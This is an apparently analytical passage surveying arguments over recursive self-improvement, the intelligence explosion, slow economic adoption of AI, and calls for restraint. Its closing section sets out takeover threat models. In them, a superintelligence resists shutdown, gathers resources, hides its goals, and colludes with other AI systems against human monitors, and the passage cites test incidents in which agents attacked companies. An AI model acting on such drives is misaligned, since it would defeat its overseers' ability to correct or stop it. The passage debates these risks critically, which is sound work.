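Thorstad raises a similar objection to Chalmers, who supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. The comparison covers only one moment, when computing was new and nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns will hold up over many generations of machines. Thorstad adds that Chalmers treats intelligence as if it were skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were, in Thorstad's view, more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Both criticisms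 succeed in removing Chalmers's evidence for the thesis, but they don't show that the thesis is false.

### Two forces in one exponent

Progress can speed up even while ideas get harder to find, provided the supply of research grows quickly enough. A growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and from which several recent models of recursive self-improvement start, includes both forces:

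$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is the productivity of each one. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, twice as many researchers get only $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6, times as much done, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ were 0, a fixed research staff could keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If $\beta$ is 0.4, each doubling of technology divides that percentage by about 1.3.

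Ord explains how economists turn this into a model of self-improvement. Let $A$ stand for how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research workforce is then $L = CA$, where $C$ is the amount of compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

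If compute stays fixed, this is the basic growth equation again, with a returns exponent of

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

So $r$ is above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. In that case, extra AI researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of the research slows it down.

If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.4, then $r$ is 1.3. After efficiency doubles, the doubled workforce gets 1.62 times as much done, but further gains are 1.32 times as hard to make, so each doubling takes 81% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, efficiency rises a thousandfold in a little over nine years, and the equation reaches infinity within eleven. If the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are swapped, $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and a thousandfold rise takes about 61 years.

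The chip figures look very different in this model. From 1971 to 2014, at one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times, while an 18-fold rise in research effort is only about four doublings. For progress to stay that steady, $L^{\lambda}$ has to rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$, which makes $\beta$ about a fifth of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1, $r$ is about 1.8. Solomonoff's four-year example, in which $r$ is 2, would then take about four years and eight months to reach infinity. An 18-fold fall in research productivity sounds like strong evidence against an explosion, but on paper it hardly delays one. (The calculation leaves out factories and capital, which researchers cannot replace.)

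This weakens part of Thorstad's answer to Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, the speed of progress is the design effort put into AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort rises in step with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. The model reaches infinity only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom supported that assumption by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software.

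Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since chip research came to need 18 times as much. But the doubling around 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors to a chip as the one around 1971. The effort per added transistor still fell enormously, so the correction reduces Bostrom's acceleration only slightly. Thorstad's better reply is that more transistors are not the same as more intelligence.

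### Exponential computing and linear results

The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad thinks few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' (2022) survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves like this, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

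Whether progress in chess and Go looks linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that the Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. A player who gains 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. Progress in computer chess is therefore linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

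Ord also shows that switching to a logarithm cannot remove a mathematical singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit as a date approaches, so does its logarithm. But the logarithm grows much more slowly before that date. Suppose a quantity is inversely proportional to the time remaining and equals 1 when a year is left. It reaches 1,000 about nine hours before the end and a million about half a minute before, but on a scale that counts powers of ten, it rises only to 3 and then 6. Some real limit would surely have intervened by then. So if the logarithmic scale matches what machines can do, Thorstad is right that an explosion would be much tamer than it looks in the raw numbers.

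The model with $L = CA$ largely avoids this problem, because $A$ in that model counts workers. It requires that AI systems become cheaper to run, but not that they become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI workers could also work on raising their own intelligence. The remaining objection is that a huge workforce may spend most of its time waiting.

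### Work that nobody can hurry

Thorstad takes his argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the other tenth cannot, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. Suppose a research project takes ten months, one of which is a training run that nobody can shorten. Even if AI does the other nine months of work in an instant, the project still takes a month. In general, if a share $u$ of the work cannot go faster and everything else goes $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

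$$\frac{1}{u + (1-u)/s}$$

| Share of the work that cannot go faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that a bottleneck sets a maximum speed, which rises if the share of the work that is hard to speed up shrinks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into a model. More capable AI systems can take over a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient ones get more done with the same compute on the tasks they already perform. For progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and human labour, capability and efficiency must both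 improve fast enough, and faster progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

Many of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes are physical. Better hardware requires mines, factories and large amounts of electricity. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. These constraints would slow any loop in which AI improves itself by designing better chips. They matter less if AI improves its own software on existing chips, so the argument about software has centred on experiments, which also use compute.

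Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain that AI research needs both thinking and compute. If the two are complements, like cooks and ovens, adding more thinkers soon achieves little and the intelligence explosion stalls. If they are substitutes, a larger or cleverer workforce can make up for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully and running only the most promising ones.

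The degree of complementarity matters a great deal, as a standard formula from economics shows. Let research output be

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

with $L$ and $C$ both starting at 1. When $\rho$ is negative, the inputs are complements, and output has a ceiling however many researchers there are. If $\rho$ is −1, an infinite supply of researchers only doubles output. If $\rho$ is −0.1, it multiplies output about a thousandfold. Someone can therefore accept that compute is a bottleneck and still expect research to speed up enormously before the bottleneck matters.

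Tom Davidson, who has written several of the main papers on the subject, replied to the compute objection in 2025 by arguing that a shortage of compute would probably not stop a software explosion in its early stages, since researchers could find ways to learn more from smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got conflicting answers. In their basic model, researchers and compute were substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which makes each full-scale experiment more expensive, the two were complements. The answer may depend on how often an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one.

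Checking results can be a bottleneck too. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that systems improve through self-training where they can check their answers, as in programming and mathematics, and do worse where they can't. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. A million AI researchers could propose a vast number of ideas, but they would still need a way to pick out the good ones. The survey covers published work, however, and AI companies may know more than they publish.

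### How short the loop can get

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, and every small gain immediately speeds up research. In practice, developers have to build and test a new system before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and his main result is about the conditions it must meet for a singularity to occur.

If each generation of a self-improving AI system takes a year, the system will have gone through only finitely many generations by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the system's capability is still finite, however large the gains become. For example, if each generation adds the square of its own capability, growth is doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but never reaches infinity. The continuous equation for the same rule does reach infinity on a definite date. Capability also stays finite if the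 generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, even one second.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If the $n$th trip takes $1/n$ years, the total time is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit. More than 12,000 trips fit into the first ten years, but no finite period is long enough for infinitely many. If the $n$th trip takes $1/2^n$ years, all of them together take exactly one year. Ord calls the requirement that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time the Zeno condition. The only other requirement for a singularity is that capability grows past every limit as the trips add up.

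In one comparison, Ord shows how little the size of the gains affects whether a feedback loop reaches infinite capability. In the first loop, the $n$th trip takes $1/n$ years and multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$. In the second, it takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$. Capability reaches infinity after about 100 years in the second loop but never does in the first.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but developers need months to improve the main stage of a model's training and might need decades to replace the machines that print chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out soon. In the tenfold example, no project that includes the training run can take less than a month.

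He suggests that an explosion might therefore go through several phases. Growth would be faster than exponential while machines took over from people and the generation time fell. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than before. It would then level off as the systems approached some ceiling.

This result gives sceptics only limited support. It counts against growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, but growth can be faster than exponential as long as the gains from each trip rise more than in proportion to capability. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This pattern never leads to a singularity, but if it continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold, and the difference from a singularity might not matter to people living through it.

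### Estimates on both sides of the line

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) looked at how much past research effort had improved AI software. They concluded that, if AI took over the research, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds that research in one sector can make research in others more productive, and that the resulting extra output can pay for still more research. Software progress that would slow down on its own might therefore keep accelerating with help from better chips and more money.

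Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiplies the strengths of the links in each loop. For example, suppose a 10% better model raises research output by 8%, which makes the next model only 4% better. The gains then shrink each round, even though AI helps at every step. Wu's rough estimate from existing data is that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

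In November 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also played down the likelihood of an explosion. As Smith reports, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further unit of progress required more research spending. From a model of self-improvement, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because it implies only that $\beta$ is above 0. In Jones's model, an explosion fails only if $\beta$ is at least as large as $\lambda$. Ideas for better chips got harder to find for decades, but $\beta$ for chips stayed well below $\lambda$.

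Tadepalli calibrated his model with data on recent AI progress and ran it many times with different plausible values. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the runs. Capability was probably improving fast enough, but efficiency was borderline, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency was improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different conditions. Wu's and Naam's calculations describe the loop as it runs now, with people still doing much of the work. Eth and Davidson consider what would happen after AI had taken over the research. A loop that is too weak today could be strong enough by then, which is consistent with Wu's finding that the loops are strengthening.

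None of the estimates can show whether an explosion will happen, because $r$ can change. Ord notes that returns can be weak over the range measured and strong beyond it, or the reverse. He regards a measured value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also want to know whether the value is rising or falling and how much shorter the generation time can get.

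## The view that powerful AI will change the world slowly

Some people accept that AI is improving quickly, and may even do most AI research one day, but don't expect the economy or ordinary life to change abruptly. They argue that hospitals, courts and building firms change slowly whatever the latest model can do. Their argument is mostly about what happens after a capable system exists, so it could be right even if diminishing returns never slow AI research.

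### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

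*AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI into methods, applications and adoption, which move at different speeds. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the large language model is an example of a method, and a code editor built on one is an application. Adoption starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and goes further when people and organisations adapt what they do to the new tool.

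Each stage has its own limits. Methods improve fastest where developers can test them easily, but much of the knowledge a job requires is unwritten, and a system can acquire it only through use. Developers have to expand that use slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars. Benchmarks can hide this problem. Passing the bar exam shows that a model's method works, but not that the model can do a lawyer's daily work, which differs from answering exam questions.

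Applications also have to be reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.

AI adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws change. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around electricity, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in uses of AI where errors do the most harm.

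They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A system might plan a company's strategy better than any executive and still control nothing, because nobody has given it access to the company's bank account. They add that AI also makes the people who use it more powerful, so an AI system should be compared with people who have good tools rather than with an unaided person. These points usefully correct arguments that assume great intelligence leads directly to control of the world. But the gap between capability and power may not last. Competing companies have a reason to hand decisions to whatever makes them best, and a sufficiently capable system might obtain access that nobody meant to give it.

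The two still hold this thesis. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), an announcement of a podcast recording with Kapoor, compares AI to electricity or the internet and contrasts it with "a runaway superintelligence".

A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but objects that this doesn't make AI the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because a technology can spread slowly and still end up doing something no earlier one did. But the essay also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, which is a large part of their claim about the next decade.

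### Nordhaus's tests

If an economic singularity were approaching, signs of it should eventually appear in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) worked out which signs to look for and set the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year, which would double output in less than four years.

The outcome of his model depends on how easily information capital (computers and software) can replace labour and other slowly growing inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. The earlier formula for research that needs both researchers and compute also applies here, where $K$ is effective information capital, $L$ is all other inputs, and $\rho = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$. Suppose $K$ and $L$ both start at 1 and only $K$ grows.

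| Elasticity σ | Output when K is 1,000 | Output when K is 1,000,000 | Capital's share of income when K is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 14 | 15% |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 96 | about 42,000 | 80% |

With an elasticity of 0.8, output never exceeds 16, however good computers get, because people still need food, buildings and care that computing can't replace. At 1.25, capital's share of income climbs towards 100%. Almost the whole economy is then information capital producing more information capital, and growth keeps speeding up. In Nordhaus's simulation, with labour fixed and capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

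He then compared the model's predictions with American data.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of replacing labour with capital | Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous, since it is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Positive, but about a century from the threshold |
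| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss the gains from computing | Negative |

The singularity hypothesis passed two of Nordhaus's six tests, both weakly, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. He published the final version of the paper in 2021.

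The tests are less decisive than the score implies. Nordhaus dated the threshold by extending slow trends at their recent pace, but his simulation shows decades of unremarkable growth before the rise. One commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that he used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very particular model of technological change. The economist Robin Hanson points out in his post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth in that model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus was therefore testing whether capital was replacing labour across the economy. A feedback loop inside AI companies could run for some time before it affected any of his figures.

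The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise monthly, with 12 indicators. For each, the Lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values expected without a transformation. It counts a recent value above 95% of the simulations as strong evidence of transformation and one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

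Both strong results, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began before today's AI. The result for growth in output and productivity, which would matter most, was neutral. The Lab kept only three of Nordhaus's tests. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio should eventually fall in a transformed economy, as each unit of capital produces more. If the Lab is right, one of Nordhaus's three negative results was not good evidence against a singularity.

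### Quiggin's knife-edge

Nordhaus mainly asked what computers can replace. *The singularity and the knife-edge*, by the economist John Quiggin (2005), asks how much computing people would want as it became cheaper. At the usual pace of improvement, computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper in 20 years. People might keep doing the same things with computers at almost no cost, and computing would then contribute less and less to growth. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, and each would start improving as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% a year around 1990.

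The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price is $p$, total spending is proportional to

$$p^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

After a thousandfold fall in price, spending halves if $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, stays the same if it is 1, doubles if it is 1.1, and rises about 32-fold if it is 1.5. Only a value very close to 1 keeps computing's share of the economy steady, which is why Quiggin called the result a knife-edge. He thought the true value was a little above 1. One possible reason was that many problems may resemble weather forecasting, one of the fields where Thompson and colleagues found only linear gains from exponential increases in computing power.

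Nordhaus compared prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 onwards, and found that the categories with the fastest price falls had slightly lost share of spending. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, and the information technology categories, taken together, gained share. The historical evidence therefore doesn't settle whether computing's share of spending will rise or fall as its price falls.

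In his *Singularity draft review* (2005), Quiggin was unconvinced that the Singularity was near but thought that even a small chance of extremely rapid growth was worth planning for. He reprinted the argument in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, whose subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. A month later, in a post that reused the 2005 title (2026), he applied it to tokens, the units in which AI companies sell their models' output. He expected AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrived. Otherwise, he thought it might transform coding and mathematics but leave much else alone, and that most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. He found the slower outcome "a bit more plausible".

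His argument is a good one against inferring economic growth from a chart of computing costs. It is less useful for predicting what AI will do, because the elasticity changes with what people can buy with computing. Demand for cheaper spreadsheets soon runs out, but a system that can do an accountant's whole job would meet part of the demand for labour, which receives more than half of national income.

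### Adoption so far

Recent figures on the spread of AI don't clearly support either side. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% of firms said they used AI in November 2025, and about 22% did in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half of all firms in early 2031. The survey counts a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm that has reorganised around AI.

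Hours of use are more informative. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that generative AI was used in 4.1% of American working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it daily, mostly for separate tasks. These figures are more than a year old, and the share of hours was rising quickly from a small base.

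Software should be one of the easiest fields for AI to change, since the models program well and most programmers already have access to them. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. It also fits Quiggin's point about demand, because people don't want three times as many apps. But downloads don't count the software that companies write for themselves, which may be where much of the extra code went.

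Figures for the whole economy are harder to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He took this as a sign that earlier investment in AI was starting to pay off, but cautioned that confirming it would take several more periods of growth. His lab's July assessment found no break from the earlier trend in productivity growth. Even if productivity kept growing at 2.7% a year, output per hour would take about 26 years to double.

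*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), offers a way to fit these observations together. It describes recursive self-improvement among the companies that make AI, which also lowers AI prices. Other firms must invest in new procedures and skills before the cheaper AI is much use to them, so the benefits lag. The draft's early estimates suggest that firms have invested too little in these changes. On this account, AI research could speed up a great deal while most of the economy barely changed.

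### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The main reply to these arguments is that earlier technologies did not supply the labour needed to adopt them. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system might plan the new layout, write the software and train the staff. Nordhaus doubts that a singularity is near, but he accepts the underlying difference, writing that steam and electricity multiplied human work while a singularity would replace human intelligence. For example, flying a plane with one pilot instead of two doubles each pilot's productivity, but flying it with none removes the limit set by pilots' labour.

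The reply is strongest where adoption is slow because skilled people are scarce or expensive, and weaker where the delay comes from liability, licensing or trust. A hospital, for example, can't get a new treatment approved faster just by hiring cleverer staff. Even there, new firms built around AI might take customers from older ones that never adapt. The AI industry's rapid growth gives the reply some support. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams calls it perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history. Rapid sales growth shows that customers expect to benefit, though many may still be experimenting.

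### Direction, speed and scale

Williams uses the essay to separate the direction of AI-driven change from its speed and scale, which people often argue about together. Believers expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence soon, and superintelligence to transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics, among whom he counts Narayanan, but he thinks their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual. These arguments don't show that the believers are wrong about the direction.

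He also thinks the believers have the better record of predicting AI's capabilities. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of forecasters with a proven record gave AI only a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and others have verified the proof. These results are good reasons to distrust low forecasts of AI's capabilities. They are much weaker evidence of how soon AI will change daily life, because a proof is finished once someone has checked it, without any hospital or factory having to reorganise.

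Williams's distinction fits Quiggin better than Narayanan and Kapoor. Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents would take over the economy and mainly doubts that they are close. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is comparable to electricity even in the long run, so they dispute where it is heading as well as how fast it will get there.

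## The view that the danger justifies restraint

Sceptics such as Thorstad and Nordhaus think that forecasts of a Singularity are exaggerated. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, took such forecasts seriously, so he wanted people to give up some of the research behind them. After meeting Kurzweil in 1998, he thought Kurzweil might well be right about what was coming but was too optimistic about the outcome.

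### Joy and relinquishment

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) and robotics. He argued that their products can copy themselves, so an engineered virus or a microscopic machine that builds more of its kind could keep spreading after its maker had lost control of it, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon also requires rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies. A small group, or even one person, could then cause destruction that had previously required a state.

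He feared a designed plague, a species of robots that would displace people, and "gray goo", a mass of self-copying nanomachines that destroys the living world. He also took seriously a slower danger, described in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. People might let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society depended on them too much to switch them off. Ordinary competition might be enough to cause this, without a hostile machine or an intelligence explosion.

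Joy considered two alternatives to stopping. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system destroys germs. Joy objected that the shield might attack the living world too. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. (Kurzweil replied that this would also mean giving up treatments for cancer.)

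Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons take great effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them may end up arming its enemies. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The precedent is less reassuring than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly kept developing biological weapons on a huge scale. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be even harder for technologies with ordinary commercial uses. He called for inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, and for a code of ethics under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and expose those who did it.

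Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, objected that Joy had overlooked the people who would try to control the technology he foresaw. In the 1950s, enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable, yet within about a year their makers faced boycotts and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid compared Joy to Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, whose warnings, they thought, had helped prevent the predicted outcomes.

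The slowing of nuclear power is a good reply to fatalism but a weaker one to Joy's proposal, since many of the people who slowed it were demanding restraint. Nuclear power is also easy to oppose, because reactors are large and their locations are public. Public pressure did much less to stop nuclear weapons, which governments developed in secret.

Brown and Duguid were right that useful nanomachines were a long way off. Joy thought the breakthrough would probably come within 20 years, but it hasn't come yet. No engineered plague of the kind he feared has broken out either, although the tools for writing DNA have become cheaper and more widely available. Joy's forecast for AI looks better. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and AI software has moved a long way in that direction, even if robot bodies haven't. Brown and Duguid were badly wrong, at least about language,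 when they wrote that computer science was about as far as it ever was from matching a five-year-old's learning, language or common sense.

Joy thought self-copying software could at worst bring down a network, whereas the case for restraint in AI now centres on software that might copy itself and act on its own. Present AI also differs from the technologies he feared because knowledge alone isn't enough to build it. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than a scientist's notes. But the finished model is a file, and anyone who steals it can copy it.

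### Why a superintelligence might be uncontrollable

Joy's doubts about controlling intelligent machines came mostly from experience. He had spent decades trying to make software reliable and thought that people overestimate their ability to design things. Other writers have made a more explicit argument, which has four main premises:

1. Developers cannot reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend, or check which goals it has.
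2. Almost any goal would give it a reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
3. It would be able to do both against human opposition.
4. It would arrive too quickly for people to learn from smaller failures first.

If all four are true, whoever builds a superintelligence will probably lose control of it, and everyone else will share the consequences. Several companies are trying to build one. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can.

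Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give the most confident version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and knowledge, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025) explains their reasoning and then disputes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case with how developers make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well at its tasks, and nobody can read those numbers and tell how the system will behave in a new situation. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but the people it produced also crave ice cream. In the same way, training that rewards helpful behaviour might produce a system with some other goal that merely coincided with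 being helpful during training.

A system can "want" something in this sense without having feelings. A chess program will protect its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to secure them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would succeed in securing these things, because it could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself within minutes and find strategies no human can anticipate.

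Some critics think the book moves too quickly from examples to conclusions. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that it doesn't fully explain its premises, and *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the book's central claim about goals barely justified. Kraus points out that nobody supervised evolution, while engineers can stop training, test the system and make changes. That difference is important, but it helps only with faults the engineers can detect, and a system with goals of its own may have a reason to hide them. Kraus also doubts that a superintelligence would win so easily, because simpler models could monitor its messages and billions of other AI systems might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out.

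El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects the whole chain because nobody has observed any of it. He argues that AI models' flattery of their users suggests too much deference rather than a drive for power. He also thinks that fear of superintelligence distracts from job losses, surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. His evidence ends in November 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside companies during tests. Flattery is also a poor example for his case, because it is a small instance of training that produces the wrong goal. Developers wanted honest answers and got systems that seek approval. He is right that nobody has seen an AI system make a serious attempt to overpower humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for one would be too dangerous.

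The premise about speed is the weakest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but may be unable to repair after launch. They argue that even if safety methods work well on weak AI systems, the first system that could kill everyone will operate in untested conditions. Kraus objects that they don't make clear why there should be such a sharp divide between weak systems and dangerous ones. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, developers can use it to help make the next one safe.

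Even if progress is gradual, some system has to be the first that could overpower its makers, and they may not get a second try. But how badly it can surprise them depends on how much it differs from the previous system. Tests on the previous system are still good evidence about the new one if the step between them is small, but may be nearly worthless if it is large. Diminishing returns and bottlenecks therefore matter even if they don't prevent superintelligence, because slower growth makes small steps more likely.

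Kraus also finds it implausible that society would do nothing in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis starts a plague, and nobody suspects AI. Kraus thinks that job losses, scams and other visible harms could alarm people well before such an attack and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks.

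Someone who doubts every premise can still find the conclusion alarming. If the four premises are independent and each is 56% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 10%. Yudkowsky once gave a journalist a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure would require each premise to be about 99.9% likely, even if someone were certain to build a superintelligence.

*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence will go well, so the race has at least a 10% chance of ending in ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10% risk, and that he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and thought only a global moratorium could reduce it. His answer is fair, because the size of a risk doesn't determine the best response to it. A 10% chance of ruin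 is an excellent reason to act, but the choice between a moratorium and better testing depends on how much each would reduce the risk and what it would require us to give up.

### What self-improvement adds

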